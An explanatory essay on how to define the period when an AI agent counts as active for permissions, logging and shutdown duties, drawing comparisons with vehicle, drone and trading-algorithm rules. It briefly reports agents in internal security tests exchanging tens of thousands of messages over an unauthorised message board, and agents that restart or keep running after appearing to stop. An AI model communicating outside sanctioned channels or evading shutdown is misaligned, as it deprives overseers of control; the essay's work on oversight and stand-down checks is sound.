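# When an AI agent counts as active: defining the period to which permissions, logging and shutdown duties attach

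## What an AI agent consists of, and why it has no single on and off state

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that lets it use tools to pursue a goal without a person approving each step. Companies use agents to write and test code, answer customers, screen job applications and reconcile accounts. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU AI Act does not define "agent". The Act regulates "AI systems" of every kind, and an agent meets each element of that wider definition.

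Suppose a rule requires an organisation to log its agent, and to be able to stop it, "while it is operating". Either the engineer who sets up the log or an inspector who asks a year later whether it covers everything it should then has to decide when the agent was operating. Such rules often include three duties. Permissions limit which files, accounts and tools an agent may use, and what it may do with them. Logging means keeping a record from which someone else can reconstruct what the agent did. Shutdown means that a person can halt the agent and that it stays halted. An agent's active period for a given duty is the time during which that duty applies, and one agent may well need a different active period for each duty.

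An AI agent is a set of separate parts that start and stop at different times, often on different machines and under different owners. This makes it harder to say when an agent is active than when a forklift is, because a forklift has an ignition key that turns it on and off.

### The parts

Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into an AI model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and so determines what actions the agent can take. This is a good starting point, but a finer division helps in working out when an agent is active.

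The model is a very large file of numbers and a program that computes with them. Each call takes in text, returns text and ends, and the next call starts from whatever text the caller sends. An agent seems to work continuously largely because software outside the model resends a long text, slightly longer each time, at every step. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding agent, from the first week of June 2026. The median call sent the model 68,000 tokens (word fragments) and got 247 back. On average, 48% of the input was the conversation so far and another 28% was messages to and from tools. In about 6% of sessions, the user or the system switched to a different model partway through.

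The harness calls the model repeatedly, sends it information each time, including information from earlier calls, and carries out the tool actions the model outputs. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes the loop for Codex, the company's coding agent, roughly as plan, edit code, run tools such as tests, observe the results, repair failures, update the status notes and repeat.

An agent has other parts besides these two. Memory is whatever the agent stores for later, such as notes, files or a database. Tools are the functions through which it reads from and acts on other systems, and Nannini and colleagues treat them as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own. Credentials are the passwords and keys that give those tools access to accounts. When credentials and permissions stay valid between tasks, the agent has standing authority. A trigger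 is a message, a schedule or an outside event that starts the harness. The agent may also launch sub-agents, which handle part of a task and have their own loops.

### One run, step by step

A run is one execution of the harness's loop, from the trigger that starts it to its last step. In a hypothetical example, an agent handles repair requests for a housing association.

1. A tenant's email arrives: no hot water. Until now nothing of the agent has been computing except a small program that watches the inbox. The credentials for the mailbox, the repair database and the parts supplier have been valid all night.
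2. The harness starts its loop. It puts together a text from its standing instructions, the email and its stored notes on the building, and sends this to the model.
3. The model computes for a few seconds and returns a request to look up the boiler's service record. After that it is idle as far as this agent is concerned, though the same model may be serving thousands of other customers.
4. The harness carries out the lookup and sends the model the result, along with everything that came before. Steps 3 and 4 repeat, perhaps a dozen times.
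5. The model requests an order for a new pump. The harness places it, and the supplier will ship tomorrow. The order is now a pending effect: an action the agent has issued that another system has not yet completed.
6. The harness launches a sub-agent to follow the delivery and to write to the tenant if the date slips.
7. The plumber's quote is above the agent's spending limit, so the model returns a question for the housing manager. The harness sends it, saves the conversation to disk and waits. The manager is in meetings until three.
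8. The manager approves. The harness reloads the conversation, the model writes a closing message to the tenant, and the loop ends. The notes, the credentials and the inbox watcher all remain, and so do the pump order and the sub-agent.

Leaving the sub-agent aside, the number of runs depends on whether the harness kept its process open during the wait. If it stayed open until three o'clock, there was one run with a long wait in it. If the harness shut the process down at step 7 and the manager's reply started a new one from the saved conversation, the log will show two runs, though the tenant and the manager would notice no difference.

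Liu and colleagues divide their data in much the same way, into "turns" that begin with a user's message and end with the agent's final response. The agent itself starts everything in between, including 87% of all model calls. The median session had three turns and 15 model calls and lasted 4.2 minutes. In sessions with more than one turn, the median share of time spent waiting for the user was 80.1%, compared with 13.7% for the model and 2% for tools.

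Both of the obvious definitions fit those numbers poorly. If an agent counts as active whenever its session is open, nothing happens during most of its active time. If it counts as active only while the model computes, a four-minute session contains about fifteen starts and stops, and harm can occur in the gaps between them. Among tool jobs of more than 30 seconds, such as long builds or test suites, 95% of the running time fell outside any call to the model. Few people would call an agent inactive while its own command is still changing files.

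### Why "running" is not a clean state

The most common complication is that agents spend time waiting. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) reports five research runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 active hours before producing a first draft. In one run, stops for usage limits added a further 6.3 hours. The agents' own timekeeping was not fully reliable. In three runs, the software condensed the agent's conversation to save space, and the agent then mistook an old "resume" message it had already handled for a new one and gave itself up to 260 seconds of extra time. The researchers took all their times from the records of the separate program that managed the runs. Such records would also be a good source for anyone who has to prove when an agent started or stopped.

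A waiting agent can also resume without a person acting. The software in *Atlas* (2026) has a mode for unattended work in which the run waits briefly for the user and, if no answer comes, proceeds on a default agreed beforehand. A run can also stay open after the work is over. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether agents can work for a length of time stated in their instructions. Of 158 reviewed runs by the Astra model, 14 explicitly slept after appearing to finish. Sleeping may be sensible when an agent is told to work for an hour on a task that takes forty minutes, but the run then shows every technical sign of being in progress while the agent is doing no work.

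An agent can also start running without a user's prompt. *Agentao* (2026) describes an agent that a scheduler launches at a fixed time to write a daily digest. Possibly nobody is there to answer its questions or approve its actions, so the host has to decide in advance what the agent can do. In one case in *GenericAgent* (2026), the agent started because the user had been away from the computer for more than 30 minutes. It was given no task, so it chose its own from its built-in routines, under a policy that ruled out payments, external publication and destructive changes. A definition that counts an agent as active only "during use" would miss that entire session.

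An agent can resume work after its process ends. In Hive, the system behind *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026), an agent can either run indefinitely at fixed intervals on a schedule it registers itself, or sit idle until a supervisor program sends it work. The production version uses the supervisor because agents that kept their own schedules sometimes stopped without notice. If an agent crashes, the operating system's service manager restarts it; if it stalls, a health check kills and restarts it. If an operator ended the process by hand and did nothing else, the agent would probably restart too. These restarts make the system more reliable, but they also make the end of a process weak evidence that the agent has stopped.

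Sub-agents raise a similar difficulty. Whether one ends together with the run that launched it depends on how the harness launched it, and a sub-agent in a separate process can easily carry on, as the one following the pump delivery does. Copies are harder still. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) note that developers can fork, clone or merge agents, and that a scheme for identifying them has to suit agents that exist for 20 milliseconds as well as for 20 years. If ten copies use one account, the account's log shows activity whenever any of them is working, and "is the agent active?" has up to ten answers. (What copying does to a shutdown order is a matter for the section on shutdown.)

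Osogami (2025) observes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* that it is not always clear what counts as a single run of inference, the computation a trained model does when someone calls it. An agent may store the result of one run and use it in another. A different agent may retrieve a half-finished result, perhaps without any sign that it came from an earlier run. Agents that keep learning can also build the outcome of long reasoning into the model and later produce it in a single step. Osogami raises this problem while proposing a limit on how many actions an agent may take in a row without a person.

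His objection to measuring agents by the amount of computing they do per run seems right. It is weaker against a definition that counts executions of the harness's loop, because software can record the loop's first and last steps. But such a record can't show where the thinking behind an action took place. If an agent's notes from Monday contain a bad plan and the agent carries it out on Thursday, a complete log of Thursday's run will still leave out the cause. Information can also pass between agents. Homeland Security News Wire reports that during OpenAI's internal security tests in July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over an unauthorised message board.

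Different parties also see different parts of an agent's activity. The company that supplies the model often sees little more than the calls it receives, so it cannot observe whole runs. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) states that the company has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' software into sessions of agent activity. The deployer, the organisation that uses the agent under its own authority, can see the runs if it operates the harness, but may know nothing about what the model's supplier keeps. A definition that depends on "the start of the run" therefore needs to specify who can record it.

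### Four states, and what "stopped" means

Four states are enough to describe an agent's activity. An agent is executing when a run is in progress and the model, the harness or a tool is doing work. It is waiting when a run is in progress but the next step depends on something outside, such as a reply, an approval or the end of a usage limit. It is dormant when no run is in progress but a trigger could still start one. It is stopped only when no run is in progress, no trigger is armed, no credential is valid and no effect is pending.

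A sub-agent's runs count as the agent's own. At half past three, the housing agent's main loop has finished, but the agent is still executing because its sub-agent is checking the delivery date.

| Part | Executing | Waiting | Dormant | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Computing on and off | Idle | Idle | Idle for this agent; may serve others |
| Harness | Running the loop | Holding the run open, or saved to disk | Off, apart from whatever listens for triggers | Off, with nothing listening |
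| Memory | In use | In storage | In storage | May stay in storage as a record |
| Tools | In use or ready | Ready | Ready | Out of reach |
| Credentials | Valid | Valid | Valid (standing authority) | Revoked or expired |
| Triggers | Armed | Armed, including the awaited reply | Armed | Removed |
| Sub-agents | May be working | Waiting, or none | None working | None |
| Pending effects | Possible | Possible | Possible | None |

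The columns for waiting and dormant are nearly the same. In both states the model is idle, but the credentials still work and something can restart the agent. Only a waiting agent has a half-finished task, which matters a good deal for logging but less for the harm the agent could do in the next minute.

The definition of "stopped" is strict because each condition rules out a way that an agent can keep having effects after it appears to have stopped. If a trigger is still armed, an agent that is idle at noon can start working at two in the morning. If a key is still valid, a restarted process or a copy of the agent can use it. The pump and its invoice will still arrive even if the association deleted the agent an hour after the agent ordered the pump.

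Homeland Security News Wire recommends what it calls a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down and then checks that it has lost access to systems and stopped all activity. It recommends including agents that work as a team. The drill is stricter than checking that a process has ended, because it also tests access. As described, however, it checks the agent at only one moment, so an agent could pass while it is still scheduled to run the next day and an order it placed the day before is still on its way.

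An agent can also fail to qualify as stopped because of a single condition. If an administrator has removed every trigger and revoked every key while a bank transfer is still going through, the agent can do nothing more, but it has not stopped in the strict sense. Under this strict meaning, an agent in regular service may go months without being stopped. It moves between executing, waiting and dormant, and reaches the fourth state, stopped, when someone retires it. A duty that ended only then would last as long as the agent was in service, which may be right for the safekeeping of credentials but is plainly excessive for a requirement that someone watch the screen.

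### How long agents work without a person stepping in

The available studies of how long AI agents work define working time differently. Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, its coding agent, from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn took around 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base and the end of holiday hobby projects may explain the decline.

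The user may have been present during a long turn in these data. Claude Code requires approval of each action by default, and full automatic approval is used in only about 20% of new users' sessions and just over 40% of very experienced users' sessions. The data also cover only interactive sessions with one product, so they provide little evidence about agents scheduled to start at night.

The Copilot figures are a few months newer and similar in size. Liu and colleagues found a median turn of 63.4 seconds, and one turn in ten lasted more than about six and a half minutes. The mean was slightly higher than that, at 396 seconds, so a small number of very long turns must account for much of the total time. One session in ten lasted about three hours or more, but sessions include time when the user is reading, thinking or away.

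Measurements of how long an agent runs differ from the much longer "time horizons" cited in discussions of AI progress. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them. Anthropic notes that, by METR's estimate, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand turns in Claude Code ran for about 42 minutes or longer.

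According to *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile of Codex use ran about 71 hours of agent turns in an average day. This total adds up the time of agents working in parallel and is equal to about three agents running around the clock. The researchers removed longer gaps, which often came from agents that were paused or awaiting input, and left out runs started by batch scripts. Both choices make sense for a study of how much work people delegate, but they exclude waiting agents and agents that no person started, which are the difficult cases for anyone defining the active period.

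OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. Over the preceding six months, people still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

Single runs can last a working day or more without human help, at least in experiments. In the five runs of *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, the human only set the model's access key and opened the terminal. A second agent then kept the work going with fixed messages, including twelve that restarted it after a usage limit had halted it.

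## How road-vehicle rules decide when an automated driving system is engaged

The rules for automated driving are probably the most developed attempt so far to attach legal duties to a period in which software is in charge. In a car that can drive itself for part of a journey, control may pass between a person and the software several times in an hour, and after a collision someone has to work out which was driving. Lawmakers call the system "engaged" or "activated" while it drives. They do not all agree on when that period starts and ends, but most of the differences make sense given what depends on the answer, which may be a report to a regulator, an entry in a data recorder or a criminal conviction.

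These rules cover Level 2 driver assistance systems and automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). A Level 2 system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the human driver must pay full attention throughout. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task, though at Level 3 a person in the seat must be ready to take back control on request. Some people have proposed grading AI agents by autonomy in a similar way, but a level describes what a system can do, so it can't be used to determine when the system is active.

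### The 30-second look-back in the United States

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, requires more than a hundred manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect since 16 June 2025, a crash is reportable only if the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. The company has five days to report if someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For crashes involving an automated driving system, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle has to be towed away. Less serious crashes that involve an automated driving system and damage property go into monthly reports, with some exceptions where the damage is $1,000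 or less.

The order's definition of "engaged" assumes the word's ordinary meaning, without describing it, and adds attempts to engage the system. If anyone tried to hand partial or full control to the system in those 30 seconds, it counts as engaged, even if it rejected the attempt, someone aborted the attempt or the handover was still under way. Suppose a driver presses the button and the system rejects the request because the lane markings are too faint. The driver doesn't notice, looks down at a phone, and the car drifts into a barrier. The system counts as engaged even though it never steered. That seems right if the regulator wants to find systems that leave people unsure who is driving.

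The 30-second look-back covers crashes in which the system releases control just before impact. Suppose a car travelling at 60 miles an hour approaches a stationary lorry, and its software sounds an alarm and releases control one second before the collision. If only the moment of impact counted, the human would be the driver and the manufacturer would have nothing to report. This can happen without the manufacturer planning it, because a system designed to hand over when it can't cope will tend to do so shortly before crashes. A rule based on the moment of impact would therefore miss many of the cases that matter most. Under the look-back, a system at that speed would have to release control more than half a mile before the lorry for the crash not to count.

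NHTSA gives somewhat different reasons. In its May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the agency says the 30 seconds allow for the time a handover takes and for possible confusion about which mode the car is in. It adds that a different figure could make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

A fixed window is crude because it includes a crash where the driver switched the system off 25 seconds earlier and then ran a red light unaided, but excludes one where the system steered into a bad situation and disengaged 40 seconds before impact. NHTSA can tolerate some unnecessary reports because counting a crash directly leads only to a report. The agency estimates that each report takes a company about two hours, expects roughly 9,600 reports and updates a year, and investigates further where it sees reason to. The same window would be very hard to defend if it determined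 who went to prison.

The five days start when the company has notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's own data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a newspaper, and it counts even if the company has not verified the facts. The company therefore cannot delay the duty by declining to investigate.

The definition of "engaged" has changed at least once. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) lists a revised definition among the main changes in the previous version of the order. In its May 2026 notice, after fourteen public comments, NHTSA kept the current order unchanged. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and will reconsider the 30 seconds when it does. The order runs for three years from 24 April 2025. NHTSA was also asking the Office of Management and Budget to reinstate its approval of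 the reporting scheme. Federal law requires this approval before anyone has to respond, so a company or lawyer relying on the order should check that it was granted.

### What the vehicle has to record

Whatever window a regulator picks, someone has to be able to show which system was on, and when. NHTSA says companies reporting under earlier versions of the American order sometimes misidentified the system, reporting a Level 2 system as an automated driving system or the reverse.

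Governments negotiate technical rules for vehicles in a forum hosted by the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), and those rules require a recorder to provide proof. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which UNECE describes as a system that, once activated, controls the vehicle's movement for extended periods without further commands from the driver. The regulation has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Chen and Hynd (2025), in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a report for the UK's Department for Transport, compare the recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, to an aircraft's black box.

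The recorder works in two layers. The first is a list of events, each with a time stamp. From Chen and Hynd's account and GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary of UN guidance on a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the main ones are:

- the feature's activation and deactivation;
- the vehicle leaving the conditions in which the feature may drive, such as a type of road;
- a request that the person take over, and any step the system took to prevent a takeover it judged unsafe;
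- an emergency manoeuvre, or a fallback in which the system brings the vehicle to a safer state by itself;
- a collision, or a severe failure of the system, its sensors or the vehicle.

These entries take little storage and are enough to show whether the system was engaged at any given moment. The system records how the car was driving in a second layer of continuous data, such as speed, movement and sensor readings, but only around a triggering event such as a collision or a fallback. Chen and Hynd note that conventional crash recorders typically record only when a crash is severe enough to set off the air bags, and so may miss a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

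An April 2026 correction to the newer UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it. Because the system can't predict such an event, it has to record continuously, holding the most recent data in memory, saving it if an event occurs and otherwise overwriting it.

The list of events has to grow with what the system can do. A session report on GlobalAutoRegs shows that when negotiators extended Regulation 157 to lane changes, they also had to decide which additional lane-change data the recorder should store.

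The newer rules are UN Regulation 185, which covers automated driving systems in general, in cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. They are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, and in *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), Connected Automated Driving expected them to take effect about a month later. But according to the legal notification (United Nations, 2026), the regulation counts as adopted, and enters into force, only if no more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so the earliest date is about the end of January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists changes to both fallback and data recording in the final version of June, so the exact recording intervals are best taken from the final text.

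Section 63a of the German Road Traffic Act, as enacted in 2017, requires a vehicle with a highly or fully automated driving function to store its position and the time whenever control passes between the driver and the system. The vehicle must store the same data when the system asks the driver to take over and when the system develops a technical fault. The data must be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. Apart from faults, the record covers only changes of control and requests for the driver to take over. The requests matter because a driver may respond late or not at all, and a log of completed handovers alone could not show that the system had asked.

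Sources disagree somewhat about what such records are for. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party agreed that their main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, and that they might also be used to establish liability, though this was not the goal. Chen and Hynd give an example in which a record that the system was in control at the time of an incident establishes that the manufacturer, or in Great Britain the company responsible for the self-driving system, would be liable instead of the person on board. This is too simple for British criminal law, under which a person can lose protection while the system is still driving.

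### Who answers for the driving during a handover

Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the Secretary of State must specify, in the authorisation for each self-driving feature, how a vehicle's user engages and disengages it. Where a vehicle has several features, the specification must make it possible to tell which one, if any, is engaged at any given moment. The Act contains no general test of engagement, so a motorway feature in a lorry and a parking feature in a small car can be engaged in quite different ways, and a court would look up the specification for the feature in question.

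Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), gives a "user-in-charge" immunity from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives during this period. A user-in-charge is someone who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but is not controlling it, while an authorised feature designed for such a person is engaged.

A transition demand is a signal from the vehicle that the person must take control by the end of a stated time, called the transition period, which starts when the vehicle communicates the demand. The Act does not specify the period's length in seconds. It requires the Secretary of State to set conditions for authorisation under which, so far as practicable, any lawful user, including users with disabilities, can perceive the demand and has long enough to prepare and take over. The vehicle must keep driving safely and legally during the period,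 give a further signal when it ends, and deal safely with a person who does not respond.

Suppose the period is ten seconds and a driver on a motorway misses the demand. The table shows whether she has immunity under British law at each point, and whether a serious crash at that point would count under the American order.

| Time | What happens | Is she immune for the way the car drives? | Would a serious crash starting now count in the US? |
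|---|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | She engages the feature | Yes | Yes |
| 14:20:00 | The car demands that she take over | Yes | Yes |
| 14:20:10 | The transition period ends; she has not reacted and the car slows down | No, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with her not responding | Yes |
| 14:20:15 | She takes the wheel and the feature disengages | No | Yes |
| 14:20:46 | She has been driving for 31 seconds | No | No |

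For five seconds, from 14:20:10 to 14:20:15, the software is driving but the person can be held liable in court for how it drives. This is justified because a driver who kept immunity for as long as the feature was engaged could ignore every demand to take over. The vehicle must be able to handle an unresponsive person, so an exception protects her from liability if it fails to do so.

Immunity can also outlast the engaged period. If a driver takes the wheel unprompted just after the car has swerved towards another lane, and a collision follows, the immunity still covers her unless the offence also results from her careless driving after she took over. Under the Act, this extension depends on what caused the offence and has no fixed limit in seconds. That is fairer to the individual than a fixed window, but it requires someone to establish the chain of causes. Once a transition demand has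 been issued and the transition period has expired, the immunity no longer covers later acts, except where the vehicle fails to deal safely with the situation.

The driver's other responsibilities end at a different point. Under other laws, the user-in-charge counts as the vehicle's driver. Someone who climbs into the back seat with the feature engaged keeps these responsibilities until another person becomes the user-in-charge or takes control, or until the feature disengages. The Act does not extend the immunity in the same way. Immunity depends on being in a position to take control, so a person who leaves the seat can lose it while keeping the responsibilities. This continuing responsibility is probably the Act's most useful idea for anyone drafting a handover rule, because it ensures that walking away does not by itself leave nobody responsible.

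A person who relies on the immunity has to prove that she was the user-in-charge at the time and that the transition period had not run out, so she depends on the car's records. UN guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would make activation and deactivation data available on the vehicle's display, though data-protection rules may limit access to the time stamps. In the example above, the court would need the time of the demand as well as the record of activation and deactivation.

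Under the Act, a user also keeps the immunity if the authorities suspend the vehicle's authorisation and the user could not reasonably be expected to know about the suspension. But someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature runs outside its authorised locations and circumstances gets no immunity.

For travel with nobody in a position to drive, the licensed operator is to have general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems throughout a "no-user-in-charge journey", including stretches in which a person drives. A journey counts as one if, at any point, the relevant feature is engaged or nobody in the vehicle is controlling the vehicle. Permission to travel without anyone able to control the vehicle is narrower and applies only while the feature is engaged.

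These rules had not been used on the road by mid-2026. A copy of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* current to 12 June 2026 still marks Part 1, which contains the power to authorise vehicles, as not in force. Without authorised vehicles there can be no users-in-charge, so the immunity did not yet apply to anyone.

### What carries over to software agents

A deployer can borrow the British method by writing down, for each agent, which recorded event starts its active period and which one ends it. But agents often have no clear act of engagement. In a car, a person tries to engage the system at a known moment, and the system either engages or does not. The housing association's repair agent starts when an email arrives. The closest equivalent to engaging it is setting up the inbox watcher, which someone did perhaps months before.

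Counting failed attempts can be applied to AI agents with little difficulty. A run that ends within a second because a credential has expired does no harm, but a log that omits such runs would hide misconfigured triggers and attempts by unauthorized people to start an agent.

The look-back applies to AI agents in principle, because an agent can end its run or pass a task to a person well before the consequences appear, but half a minute is too short. That is a long time on a road, where mistakes at speed usually show quickly. The repair agent's pump will ship the day after the order, and a wrong payment may surface in an audit the following spring. A look-back also needs an event to count back from. Witnesses and sensors can establish when a crash began and ended, but nobody may notice when a file leaks or a job application is wrongly rejected. Setting the period by cause rather than by a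 fixed time, as the British immunity does, would handle such delays better, but it would require records that connect an action to its source, which may lie in an earlier run.

An agent's request for approval resembles a transition demand, and the British conditions make a good checklist for one. They cover whether the person can perceive the request, whether there is enough time to respond, whether the system stays safe in the meantime, whether a signal marks the end of that time, and what happens if nobody answers. A car at speed cannot wait for an answer, so it needs a safe fallback, but most agents can wait for hours with little harm. With an agent, the risk is more likely to come from a default that lets it proceed when no answer arrives, as in Atlas's unattended mode. The Act also assumes someone in the driver's seat with one vehicle to mind. The housing manager is in meetings until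 three and may have requests from twenty agents waiting, so it would be absurd to make her responsible after ten seconds of silence, and even a day might be too short if the message never reached her.

The assumption of a single body is the hardest part of the vehicle rules to apply to AI agents. A vehicle is in one place and has one set of wheels, so the rules can sensibly require that anyone be able to tell which feature is engaged at a given moment. Ten copies of an agent can work at once under one account. The software stops steering when a driver takes the wheel, but the sub-agent may go on writing to the tenant about the delivery after the housing manager takes over a repair. The operator's duties on a journey without a user-in-charge are a better model for agents, since they cover the whole journey however often control changes during it.

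Road rules also offer little guidance on dormant agents. A car whose self-driving feature is off normally stays where it is until a person does something, so neither the American window nor the British immunity has to deal with a system that starts on its own. Drink-driving law comes closer, since in some countries it applies to a person in charge of a parked car.

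## How the period of operation is defined for drones, trading algorithms and weapons

Road rules mostly assume that a person in or near the vehicle marks the start or end of a period of operation by pressing a button or taking the wheel. Aviation authorities had to drop that assumption when aircraft began to fly with nobody aboard. Financial regulators have dealt with software that started trading by accident after nine years of disuse, and the law on landmines covers devices that stay dangerous long after the soldiers who laid them have left. The rules for aviation, finance and weapons define the period differently, largely because each set is meant to prevent different harms.

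### Drones: from ready to move until the motors are off

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for civil aviation, sets the standards for accident investigation in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind most international aviation law. An event is an accident only if it happens within a defined period and results in death or serious injury, major damage to the aircraft, or the aircraft being missing or inaccessible. The country where the accident happens must then open an investigation.

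For a manned aircraft, the period starts when any person boards with the intention of flight and ends when all such people have disembarked, whether or not the engines are running. A passenger who falls in the aisle and breaks a hip while the aircraft is still at the gate has therefore had an aviation accident, but a cleaner who does the same before anyone has boarded to fly has not.

The existing definition of an aircraft accident covered only a period that starts when someone boards, so a drone could have fallen into a crowd without causing an "accident". ICAO's *Proposed Changes to Definitions in Annex 13* (2008) proposed a second period because unmanned aircraft carry no passengers and their accidents would not meet the existing definition. This period starts when the aircraft is ready to move with the purpose of flight, and ends when it has come to rest at the end of the flight and its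 primary propulsion system is off. The same wording now appears in *Definition of Aircraft Accident and Serious Incident* (2004), guidance from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch that has evidently been updated since that date.

Unlike the manned definition, which is based on the people who might get hurt, the unmanned one is based on the machine that might hurt them. That is why the unmanned period ends only when two conditions are met. Coming to rest is not enough, because a drone that has landed with its propellers still turning can injure whoever picks it up. The start is less precise. Nobody has to do anything at the moment a drone becomes "ready to move", so an investigator may have to infer that moment from the pre-flight checks. If a battery damaged in a hard landing catches fire in the van on the way home, the period doesn't cover the fire.

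Under the British guidance, the event must fall within the period of operation, but the injury may prove serious later. An injury is serious if, among other possibilities, it puts someone in hospital for more than 48 hours, starting within seven days of the injury. A rule for AI agents could likewise cover harm that becomes apparent after the agent stops, provided the event that caused it happened while the agent was active.

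ICAO's paper also deals with flights with no known end. An aircraft counts as missing once the official search has ended without finding the wreckage. One country objected that investigators would then have no concrete evidence of what had happened. The secretariat kept the category, reasoning that an unsuccessful search indicates that an accident most likely occurred. Similarly, when an agent's log records the start of a run but no end, there is reason to suspect that something went wrong.

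Countries also disagreed about near misses. Some wanted to be able to classify and investigate incidents outside the accident period, because they could learn from them. The secretariat preferred one period for accidents and serious incidents, since the two differ only in their result. A single period is easier to apply, but it excludes near misses in the hangar, even instructive ones.

A separate American rule starts its period later. The Federal Aviation Administration's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) requires drones to broadcast their identity for safety, national security and law enforcement. Under the text in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a drone with built-in identification equipment may fly only if that equipment works "from takeoff to shutdown". If a propeller cuts through a tendon in the operator's hand while the drone is on the ground,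 ready to fly, that can be an accident under the international definition, even though the drone did not yet have to be broadcasting. The difference is reasonable because the broadcast lets people identify a drone in the air, and before takeoff the operator is usually standing next to it.

The American rule also covers equipment failure. According to the copy of the design requirements on CustomsMobile, the drone must be unable to take off if its identification equipment is not working. It must then check the equipment continuously and notify the person at the controls of any failure. That person must land as soon as practicable, under the provision reproduced in Rupprecht Law's *Section 89.110 Operation of standard remote identification unmanned aircraft*. Cutting the power instead would be worse, because the drone would fall. An equivalent harness for an agent would start a run only if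 logging works, and would bring the agent to a safe halt if logging fails during the run.

### Trading algorithms: while the firm is sending orders

In algorithmic trading, software decides details such as when to place an order, at what price and for how many shares. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires an investment firm, "during the hours it is sending orders to trading venues", to monitor this activity in real time for signs of disorderly trading. The UK has kept its own version since Brexit, so a firm active in both places has to check both texts.

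The period is defined for the firm as a whole. For as long as the firm is sending orders, it must monitor everything that trades under its trading code, including its clients' algorithms. If ten copies of an algorithm use one trading code, nobody has to work out which of them is active, as they might with copies of an AI agent. Sending an order is also easy to prove, since both the firm and the exchange record it.

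A firm can stop sending orders and still have orders waiting at an exchange. If it sends its last order at three o'clock and the market reaches the price stated in the order at four, the trade goes through an hour after the firm stopped sending orders. Article 12 of the European Commission's regulation therefore also requires a firm to have "kill functionality", an emergency means of immediately withdrawing some or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue it is connected to. An unexecuted order is a pending effect, like the pump that the housing association's agent ordered, and the firm needs to be able to cancel it for as long as it is pending.

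In its introductory remarks to the regulation, the European Commission explains that different risks call for different controls. Firms should check orders before submitting them, watch for disorderly trading as it happens, and monitor market and credit risks after the trades. The regulation therefore attaches each control to the stage where it is useful, rather than setting a single period in which an algorithm counts as "active".

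### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, shows what a test based on sending orders can miss. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight had a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the whole amount. In 2003 Knight stopped using one of the program's functions, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers, where it could still run. A counter stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

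In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to begin on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. Reusing the flag would have been harmless if Knight had removed the old code from all eight servers, but a technician missed one, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

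On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced millions of orders to the market and more than 4 million trades, around 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

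Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. This made the problem worse, because incoming orders then triggered the old Power Peg code on those servers as well.

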